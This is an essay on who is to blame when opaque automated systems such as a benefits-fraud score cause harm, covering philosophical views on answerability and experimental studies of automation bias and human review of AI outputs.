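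People can also be to blame for harms that were unlikely. A drunk driver will probably get home without hitting anyone, but we still blame him if he hits someone. The randomness of training therefore excuses the developers for not predicting the man's score, but not for failing to measure how often the model is wrong or for hiding the result. Developers who tested the model thoroughly, published its error rates and warned agencies not to stop payments on the score alone have a good defence against blame, though they might still have to pay compensation. The argument from profit is more convincing when applied to liability, because it concerns who should bear the cost of mistakes, whether or not anyone did wrong.

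### A good record

The caseworker may not need to know how the software works if she knows how often it is right. Buijsman (2026) describes several versions of this view in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* before arguing against it. London points out that medicine has often used treatments without understanding why they worked. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can understand how it works, they will miss some diseases that the opaque one would have found. Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of a system's outputs, as the auditor did with groups A and B.

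Durán and Jongsma, who also defend this view, don't equate reliability with a high score on a test. Software that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on the test data, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is no evidence of crime.

It also matters which figure the caseworker relies on. In the auditor's test, the fraud model was right on 89% of all claims but only 29% of the flagged ones. The 29% is the relevant figure for a flagged claim, and it doesn't give her a good reason to stop a payment. If the model had flagged 50 people and 48 of them had committed fraud, she would have had a good reason, even without knowing how the model worked.

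A record can therefore supply part of the knowledge that the epistemic condition requires. The caseworker knows what risk she is taking, though she doesn't know that this claim is one of the mistakes. If she knows the record is bad and still stops payments because of the score, she is blameworthy. A good record helps to excuse her, as it did the radiologist, and she can cite it when the man asks why she trusted the software.

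### An answer that someone can check

The caseworker might check the output itself instead of relying on a record. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, illustrates when this is possible. He can check his daughter's claim that she has cleaned her room by going to look, but if she says that school was "great", he can only ask her what made it great.

An output is *verifiable* if there is an independent way to find out whether it is right. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is. Robbins also counts moves in games such as chess as verifiable, because winning shows that they were good. An output is *non-verifiable* if no such check exists. A hiring program's choice of the best candidate is non-verifiable because reasonable people disagree about what makes a candidate good. Even if the person it picks does well, someone it rejected might have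 done better.

Robbins argues that users have no ethical need for an explanation of an output they can verify. A doctor who can check the output with a biopsy already has all the control she could want. When an output can't be verified, people need to judge the considerations behind it, but he doesn't trust programs such as LIME to reveal them. He compares using one to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to any of its members.

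The distinction is helpful, but people often don't verify outputs that they could. The doctor orders a biopsy when the software reports cancer, but when it reports a harmless mole, she will probably send the patient home. If the software is wrong, nobody will find out until the patient is ill. Lang and colleagues' radiologist skipped the biopsy for the same reason. Similarly, a bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid the loan.

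An investigator could probably establish in a few days whether the man committed fraud. But the caseworker has only minutes, and the agency stops the payment before anyone investigates. Checking outputs can replace inspecting the process only if someone checks the outputs that would cause harm before they do. If the caseworker could easily have made such a check, she can be to blame for skipping it, on the same terms as for any other culpable ignorance.

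### Answering for bad luck

Now suppose the software had an excellent record and the caseworker checked everything she could. She is not to blame for the man's loss, but she may still have to answer to him for it.

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener defends this view with a case from Bernard Williams, which he discusses in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024). A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck, although he was driving carefully. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that the driver is *strictly morally answerable* for the accident. It is enough for this that

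1. he caused the harm, and
2. he already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, as every driver does.

Kiener's driver took care, so he is not to blame, but he still owes the child's parents an account of what happened. This duty is "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault, just as taking care is no defence against strict liability.

To support this, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, the reason remains, and they should do the next best thing. Parents who fail to take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver's precautions didn't save the child, so the next best thing includes facing the parents, telling them what happened and assuring them that he took care. If he said that it was just bad luck and nothing to do with him, most people would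 find him callous. Kiener claims only that strict answerability best explains what the driver ought to do, not that he has proved it exists.

The driver seems to owe the parents more than compassion. A passer-by could show them compassion too, and the parents would still want to hear from the driver.

### Shoemaker's objection

The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. He holds that people are answerable for harms that reflect their judgement, and a driver who did everything right has no judgement to correct. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), he also objects that a person is answerable for doing something only if they had access to the reasons against it, which requires an opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation. A driver who could not have foreseen the harm had no such opportunity.

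Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but he distinguishes the opportunity at the moment of action from a prior opportunity to take precautions. The driver could do nothing about the child when the accident happened, but earlier he could have his brakes serviced and decide to drive slowly near houses. He would take these precautions to avoid hitting anyone, so he would be responding to the reasons Shoemaker has in mind.

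The same reply works for opaque software. The caseworker can't find out why the score is 0.82, but she can ask for payslips or phone the man before she stops his money. The head of department can require a second opinion. People who could take precautions like these must answer for a wrongly stopped payment, even if the cause was a fault that nobody could have imagined. They don't have to explain the model. Kiener says that answerability differs from explainability, and that sometimes it is enough to apologise or to say briefly that one did one's best.

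Kiener also thinks that anyone with an obligation to guard against a harm has had a prior opportunity to do so, but offices don't always work like that. The agency's manual might make the caseworker responsible for preventing wrongly stopped payments, while the software stops payments automatically and only lets her add a note afterwards. The manual would then assign her an obligation she had no way to fulfil. It seems better to say that she never really had that obligation, and that whoever designed her job must answer to the man.

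The caseworker may sincerely answer, "I had good reason to trust the score," but that explains only why the caseworker relied on it. The man may also need to know what the 0.82 was based on, because he can hardly appeal against it otherwise.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks that AI leaves us with too many responsible people, not too few. He imagines Carol, who writes software that makes a car speed up when the road is clear. The software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

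According to Kiener, Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, and Dan's responsibility does not reduce Carol's. If one of them contributed more, that person may have a stronger duty to answer, and the victims may reasonably go to that person first.

The claimant could therefore demand answers from the caseworker, the head of department and the provider's developers. Each might tell him that they had done their best. Kiener thinks the real practical difficulty is that so many people are answerable. His argument fills the gap in answerability, but it doesn't make anyone blameworthy who wasn't already.

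### Do people know what they are doing?

Vallor and Vierkant call the epistemic and control conditions a "red herring" in debates about AI, because people often fail to meet them even without software. Experiments suggest that hunger, tiredness and cues that people don't notice affect their decisions, and that people often make up the reasons they give afterwards. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate, but argue that if gaps in knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, it wouldn't make sense to hold people responsible for decisions made without AI either.

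Like Caputo, Søgaard and Stamatiou compare humans with machines and find brains harder to inspect than neural networks. They argue that the all-or-nothing dilemma about developers also arises for human actions, and that the traditional idea of responsibility is the problem. Such comparisons could support the conclusion that the caseworker is responsible despite the opaque score, or that nobody is responsible for very much. Some philosophers doubt that humans can be responsible agents at all.

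Vallor and Vierkant avoid that conclusion by changing what justifies blame. They draw on Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible is justified because it makes them more responsible over time. The agency would then ask whether blaming the caseworker will teach her and her colleagues to handle scores better, and her ignorance of the model would not settle whether to blame her. This kind of responsibility is forward-looking and doesn't require that she deserve the blame. It faces an objection that Vierkant later raised about accountability, that it might also cover people who played no part in the harm.

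The comparison also confuses ignorance of one's own motives with ignorance of the facts of the case. The experiments suggest that the caseworker may not know why she stopped the payment, but her excuse is that she didn't know the claim was honest. Someone with little insight into his own motives can still know that a gun is loaded, and we would judge him differently if he didn't. The experiments give us no reason to stop caring whether people know such facts.

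Vallor and Vierkant are more persuasive about what they call the *vulnerability gap*. Being held responsible changes people because other people's anger and disappointment can hurt them. Software can't be hurt, and large organisations shield many of the people who build and run it. The caseworker may have to face the man across a desk, but whoever set the threshold at 0.80 probably never will. Making the head of department hear some of the appeals in person might change that, but letting people inspect the model wouldn't.

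### What the man is owed even if the score is right

Suppose the man really had committed fraud, and the caseworker stopped his payment without opening his file. The score was right, but he could still complain that nobody had considered his case. She neglected what we might call a duty of *due consideration*, which is to take into account a person's circumstances and what he has to say before deciding something important about him.

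Buijsman collects several arguments for such a duty. Meyerson and Mackenzie, who write about legal procedure, hold that defendants should have a chance to speak even if the court would reach the right verdict without hearing them. Vredenburgh defends a right to *informed self-advocacy*, which includes being able to navigate a system of rules and get mistakes corrected. Lazar argues that AI gives some people power over others, and that in a democracy this power is legitimate only if those who hold it can explain how they use it.

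None of these arguments depends on how accurate the software is. The software's good record might excuse the caseworker for an honest claimant's loss, but she or the agency could still be to blame for how she treated him.

However, she can give the man due consideration without understanding the model if she reads his file, listens to him and makes up her own mind. The model's opacity makes it wrong to rely on the score when the score replaces these steps, because then nobody can tell him what counted against him. Buijsman notes that an agency could publish the system's goals, error rates and biases. This would help claimants protest against the system as a whole, but not dispute individual decisions.

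Robbins (2019) takes a stricter view in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the kind of system that makes it. Many uses of AI are harmless and need no explanation. Refusing someone a loan does need one, so he thinks banks shouldn't leave that decision to opaque machine learning. He thinks making the software explainable would be pointless, because an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable, and they could have had a programmer write those into ordinary rules.

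That last step leaves out how considerations combine. A bank may know that income, debts and past payments are all acceptable grounds, yet not know how much weight each should have, which software can learn from data. Robbins's main point still holds, and it applies to the benefits office as well, where stopping someone's income requires reasons whether a person or a system does it.

### In defence of guidance that nobody understands

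In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira argues that people can follow guidance they don't understand without losing their agency. A child who avoids a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe from burns as one who knows what heat does to skin. Ferreira calls the first child's behavior *mere conformity*, in contrast to *knowing conformity*, where the child understands the reason for the rule.

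Adults also rely on conclusions they have not checked. Patients follow medical advice they would need years of training to assess, and a court sometimes accepts another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, because it lacks the expertise. Ferreira calls such arrangements a *division of deliberative labour*, which allows people to achieve more than they could by working everything out for themselves.

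Ferreira assumes that the process works and serves a good purpose, and thinks that people can judge an inscrutable process only by its results. Ferreira also concedes that algorithms differ from human experts in one important way, because a patient can in principle ask a doctor for reasons but nobody can have such a discussion with an inscrutable algorithm. The people who built the algorithm must still account for their own choices, such as the data they trained it on and the goal they gave it.

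The argument is strongest when people follow guidance about their own lives. The child and the patient want to be safe and healthy, and they suffer if the advice is bad. The caseworker follows guidance about someone else, who never agreed to trust the software and loses his income if it is wrong. Ferreira may be right that relying on the score doesn't make the caseworker less of an agent, although Zeiser would say the decision is less her own if she doesn't know what factors go into the score. But if Ferreira is right, the caseworker can't use the software's opacity as an excuse, because she was still the one who stopped the payment.

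### Giving the software a different job

Many agencies deal with opaque software by having a person check its outputs. Buijsman argues that they should avoid this. One reason is that people are bad at judging when to follow a system. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Without help, they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they scored 53.9%, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed. Relying too much on a system is also common. Dell'Acqua found that professional recruiters chose worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. A system's good record therefore doesn't guarantee that people will make good decisions with it.

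The other reason is that a person who only accepts or rejects a score has few reasons of her own to give. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still led to better results in some office, the argument from results would favour using it there. The arguments about being heard and being able to dispute a decision would still apply.

He would still let agencies use opaque AI, but for something other than producing an answer that a human then approves. One hospital system suggests diagnoses for doctors to consider and tests that would help decide between them, rather than telling them whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors then make a diagnosis from test results they understand, and can explain it without mentioning the software. At a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues describe, software automatically pays straightforward claims. Employees assess the rest without AI, so anyone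 whose claim fails can ask a person who knows why.

The benefits agency could copy the insurer. Of the 1,000 claims in the auditor's test, the software would then have passed 860 for payment, including 10 fraudulent ones, and sent the other 140 to caseworkers, who would see the files but not the scores. A caseworker who stopped a payment would have her own reasons. She would be answerable for the decision, and blameworthy if she made it carelessly, as she would have been before the agency bought the software.

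But honest claimants in group A would go through this examination far more often than other honest claimants. They would wait longer for their money and have to produce more documents, and some would lose their benefit because a caseworker made a mistake during the examination. The agency would therefore still need someone to run the auditor's test.

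## Do people who are able to inspect an output catch its errors?

People often miss errors in automated outputs even when they have the means to catch them, although agencies that have a person review a score usually expect the reviewer to notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this expectation by giving people flawed outputs along with something to inspect, such as the model's workings, an explanation or the evidence, and counting how many errors they reject. Some aids that seem to help people inspect an output make them more likely to accept it.

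### One bedroom, three bathrooms

For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom. The model used two factors for some participants and eight for others.

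The experiments included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. Anyone who could see that figure could have noticed the error. But in the first experiment, people who saw the model's workings stayed closer to its price than people who didn't. The second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result. People who saw the workings of the two-factor model corrected it less even though they understood it better, as shown by their more accurate predictions of its outputs.

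In the third experiment, participants estimated every apartment's price before they heard about the model, and seeing its workings no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, a message in red pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest another possible cause in the first two experiments, where participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own. Those who understood the model guessed a high price and may then have stayed too close to it.

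The participants were laypeople, the study used only one kind of model, and the invented apartment had no real price to compare their answers with. The researchers did find the model's workings useful, because they chose the odd apartments by looking at the $350,000 and working out where it would cause problems. They were looking for the model's faults, as an auditor does, while the participants were trying to price the next apartment, which is closer to a caseworker's job.

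### Professionals and wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A caseworker who stops an honest man's payment because of a fraud score of 0.82 makes an error of commission. If she pays a fraudulent claim because its score was low, she makes an error of omission.

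Expertise gives some protection against accepting wrong outputs. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fictitious and its error rate was high, so these figures don't show how often radiologists make errors in a hospital.

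Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure is not comparable with Dratsch's, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Right advice corrected a wrong judgement only 29 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good on this task. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

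Training people to evaluate AI output may not be enough for them to catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians with flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, after statistical adjustment. The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so it does not show whether they did worse than they would have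 with no recommendations.

None of these three experiments tested whether an explanation helps. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that did. In that experiment, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an AI system gave people reading X-rays a verdict and a heatmap (a coloured overlay on the image). Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

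### Doctors who checked the sources

Text from a medical textbook gives a doctor more to check than a heatmap does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For every question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

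Overall, this raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. But when a physician was right and the model was wrong, she kept her own answer in 23 of 25 cases if she judged that none of the sources supported the model, and in only 8 of 23 if she thought at least one did.

These physicians had committed to an answer and then examined the evidence piece by piece, so they weren't following the machine blindly. In the 15 cases where they gave up a right answer, inspecting the evidence misled them. Chanda and colleagues think this probably happened because a source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A caseworker could make the same mistake after reading that a claim is suspicious because of the man's earnings, finding a payslip in the file, and taking it as confirmation.

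The finding rests on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the sources, so physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined to see support for the model's. The physicians also couldn't look anything up elsewhere, as they could at work.

### Showing the evidence or explaining the answer

Two larger experiments compared different kinds of help. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model.

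Irons and colleagues report each group's overall accuracy and how often it accepted an answer. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors each group caught and how many correct answers it rejected.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
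| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The people with explanations were the fastest, missed most of the errors, and were just as confident as everyone else. They hardly ever rejected a correct answer, so their overall accuracy wasn't significantly lower, and an organisation that tracked only that measure might not have noticed the missed errors.

The comparison is a little unfair to explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether or not it was right. It sometimes objected anyway. An explanation that gave the case for and against each answer might have done better, but a provider that wants people to use its software has little reason to include the case against.

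In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of AI assistance that would improve people's judgments when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by a language model were accurate. Across ten versions of the task, some had no help and others saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's work, including its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. It judged 60% of these correctly, while people without help judged 69% correctly.

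Only the search results with the selected quotations met the researchers' goal. When the fact-checker was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they did about as well as people without help. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, when it was right. When it was wrong, people did significantly worse than without help, even though they still had all the quotations and had read several warnings that the summary could mislead them.

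These results changed with practice. In a later round, after people in the same pool had gained experience, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with a verdict and confidence made them perform worse than no help. A review tool that works for new staff may therefore need retesting a year later.

### Why some explanations help

People often skip checking when the effort seems greater than the benefit. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it might have taken half an hour.

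Suppose the caseworker reads, "The claim gives March earnings of £600, but line 14 of the employer's record gives £900." She can look at line 14, and if the figure there is £600, she has caught the error in ten seconds. If she reads instead that the man's earnings "show an irregular pattern consistent with under-reporting", she has to go through all his payslips to find out whether that is true. By then she has done most of the work of assessing the claim herself, so the explanation saves her time only if she believes it without checking.

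This account fits much of the evidence. The passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment let people compare an answer with the article's own words, whereas the explanations gave them another machine-generated judgment. The explanations also did more harm when the answer was a list or summary, which takes longer to check than a place name. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a similar argument by Fok and Weld, that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone because they don't let people verify the answer.

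The effort of checking can't be the only reason people miss errors, though. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw everything had the same quotations as the people who did well, so checking took no more effort for them. Once they had a verdict and a plausible argument for it, they may have seen less reason to check. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a related finding, that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The apartment experiments suggest that an explanation can also take up attention that a person needs for the case.

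In the fact-checking study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, and some compared the explanations with the evidence. It is easier to find errors this way when an explanation makes specific claims and the evidence for them is close at hand.

### Making people look, and what it costs

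The best-known remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's output. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think about the case first. It removed the harm that transparency caused in the apartment experiments, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. In the benefits office, the caseworker would read the file and record "pay" or "stop" before seeing the score.

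This has two drawbacks. She has to assess every claim as if there were no software, which takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save. She may also become too attached to her own answer, as the people judging hotel reviews did. *Justified or Just Convincing?* reports that such measures reduce over-reliance without improving *appropriate* reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Deciding first is also no guarantee, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all done so.

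Directing people's attention to the doubtful cases takes less effort. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this approach with 72 physicians, who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If all the models shared an error, the light would be green, and a physician who had learned to trust it might check the advice less carefully than she would have without the light.

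Jain and colleagues let the AI fact-checker decide alone wherever it was confident. People given evidence judged only the sentences it was unsure about, and the researchers took the majority view. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It saves much human effort, but nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. An agency would have to find those another way, such as by testing a sample of old cases.

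### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer who catches errors can still make the results worse, because she may also overturn outputs that were right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer inspects all of them and catches 40% of the errors, which is 20, leaving 30. She also wrongly overturns 4% of the 950 correct outputs, which is 38. There are now 30 + 38 = 68 errors, 18 more than before the review.

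She overturned a correct output only once in 25 times, which doesn't sound careless. The trouble is that there are 19 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors she catches and w the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns, review reduces the number of errors only if

w × (1 − e) < c × e.

If 5% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors, she reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns fewer than about 2.1% of the correct outputs. Even if she caught every error, the limit would be only about 5.3%.

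The same reviewer, with the same skill, would be very useful for checking the claims that the fraud software flags, because most of those flags are wrong. In the auditor's test, the software flagged 140 claims, of which 100 were honest. If she reviewed only those 140 claims, she would save 40 honest people from losing their payments and let through one or two frauds.

Irons and colleagues' results also look different when fewer answers are wrong. The group with three passages was the best at catching errors. But if people rejected answers at the same rates when only 50 of 1,000 were wrong, that group would end up with about 160 errors, and the group with explanations with about 48. These figures show that an agency can't choose a review method by the share of errors it catches, but they shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because people would probably reject fewer answers once they noticed that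 most were right.

Counting errors gives each one the same weight, but some may be worse than others. In the example, the reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 38. If each error she removes would have cost an honest person his rent, and each one she adds is a small overpayment that the agency can recover, the review may be worth having. By this measure, it is justified if an error she removes is at least 1.9 times as bad as one she adds. Someone at the agency has to judge how the two compare, and that person usually isn't the reviewer.

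### Who could have seen it coming?

Suppose the caseworker opens the file, reads the explanation, looks at the evidence and still misses the error. The agency may reply that she had everything she needed. The experiments weaken the case for blaming her, since trained people who were trying to get the answer right missed errors with the evidence on their screens. If most competent people in her position would have missed this error, her missing it is poor evidence that she was careless. One condition for blaming her was that an inspection would have revealed the error. This should mean that it would probably have revealed the error to a competent person using the tools she had, because nearly everyone can miss an error that is visible in principle.

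The fact that most people miss an error can be an excuse for missing it, because nobody can simply decide to notice something. Speeding is different. Drivers can decide to slow down, so each is at fault even if most of them speed. The caseworker can still take steps that make noticing more likely, such as reading the file before she looks at the score. If the agency gave her time to do this and told her to do it, she is to blame for not doing it.

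We also can't tell from an average what one person was capable of. When physicians had the right answer and saw support for a wrong one, they kept their own answer 8 times out of 23. The experiments give a reason to doubt that the caseworker was at fault, but anyone judging her would still have to ask how she handled this file.

If reviewers can be expected to miss errors, a reviewer is less responsible for missing them and whoever designed her role is more responsible. The head of a fraud department can't know which errors her staff will miss, but she can know they will miss many, just as she can know the software will flag honest people. She may decide whether staff see the software's score before or after the file, what evidence appears beside it, and how many claims they must get through in a day. If the software provider designed the screen and the agency can't change it, the provider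 shares responsibility for what staff overlook on it.

The department head can't infer how well her own staff catch errors from these experiments, which mostly used invented cases or questions, often with far more errors than a working system would make. She could measure it by mixing a hundred old claims with known outcomes into the daily work and counting how many wrong scores her staff catch and how many right ones they overturn. If they catch 40% of the errors and she keeps assuring claimants that a person checks every decision, she is relying on a safeguard that she knows fails more often than it works. If she has never measured it, she has neglected a simple precaution within her power, and she is a better candidate for blame than the caseworker who read the file and missed the mistake.

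## Who has been blamed when automated decisions went wrong?

The head of the fraud department may deserve more blame than the caseworker who missed an error, but people may instead blame whoever was closest to the harm, or even the person who suffered it. Researchers have studied blame in experiments where participants know that an automated system caused the harm. But in two government scandals, Robodebt in Australia and Horizon in Britain, officials defended the systems for years, and the people those systems had wronged were blamed first.

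### Does an explanation change whom people blame?

Many people want software to explain its decisions because they hope this will make it easier to hold humans responsible. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations constructed after the decision could make it harder.

One worry is that software that appears to give reasons will look blameworthy, because people blame each other partly for acting on bad reasons. Another is that a counterfactual explanation can suggest that the person the software judged had control over the outcome. If the benefits agency writes to the man that it would have kept paying him if he had not moved house, his neighbours may conclude that he brought the trouble on himself, and the developers have an interest in letting them think so. Lima and colleagues say little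 about people in the caseworker's position, except that they may absorb responsibility from the developers because they are closer to the harm.

This is an argument about what people are likely to think. Three of its four authors later tested part of it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023), which reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. In the first, 209 people read that an AI system had rejected Taylor's application for a job at a company called Systemy. Some participants read no explanation, some read that Taylor lacked experience, and others read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. They then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI system, its developer and Systemy each deserved.

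Citing Taylor's lack of experience did not detectably change how much participants blamed any party. The sexist explanation raised blame for the developer and Systemy, but not for the AI system. In the second experiment, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system classed a woman with heart attack symptoms as non-critical. The sexist explanation again raised blame for the developer. When the woman died, participants blamed all three parties more, and the effect was strongest for the hospital.

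So adding an explanation did not by itself shift blame to the machine, at least in these stories. The worry about affected people remains open, because the researchers didn't ask how much blame Taylor deserved. They also cite an older study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake, so the effect may depend on the setting.

What did matter was whether the explanation revealed a wrong, which a company that picks its own explanations can usually avoid.

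### An AI pilot and the general who sent it

Some philosophers predict that people will want to punish someone for harm done by a machine even when no human deserves punishment. John Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap*. It matters because people determined to blame somebody may pick the wrong target, and others can steer them towards one.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, looked for this gap in three countries. They analysed answers from 307 people (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Everyone read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. For roughly half the participants, the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and for the rest it was EMEX2, an AI system capable of taking its own decisions.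 Participants rated the causal and moral responsibility of both the pilot and the general in separate questions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants thought the bombing equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but their average rating for it was still above the middle of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. Kneer and Christen measure the size of such differences with *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

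| Country | Human pilot rated above AI pilot (*d*) | General rated higher with AI pilot (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

People assigned the pilot and the general, on average, about the same responsibility whether the pilot was a human or an AI, so they did not treat the massacre as a mere accident when a machine carried it out. But they held the general who sent the AI less responsible than a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself.

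For the head of the fraud department, this suggests that automating a decision exposes her to more blame than delegating it to her staff, but less than making it herself. The study supports this only loosely, because it used a single story about a war crime and people from three rich democracies. The story also left out whether the general could have inspected EMEX2 before he sent it. None of these experiments varied that, so we can't tell from them whether people blame someone more for failing to inspect a system than for relying on one that nobody could inspect.

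### The person nearest the machine

Blame often falls on the human operator, even one who had little control. Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes blame that might otherwise have fallen on the technology and the company behind it.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, is a disputed example. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the test driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Accident investigators concluded that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly. The driver may well have been at fault, but the case fits Elish's description to the extent that several failures contributed to the death and only the driver faced charges.

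In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. For each emergency, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system greyed out none, two, four or five of them as unsafe. The right action was available in every emergency except the last, when every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

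People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause it, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with all six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but hardly anyone did, and it would not have saved the drone.

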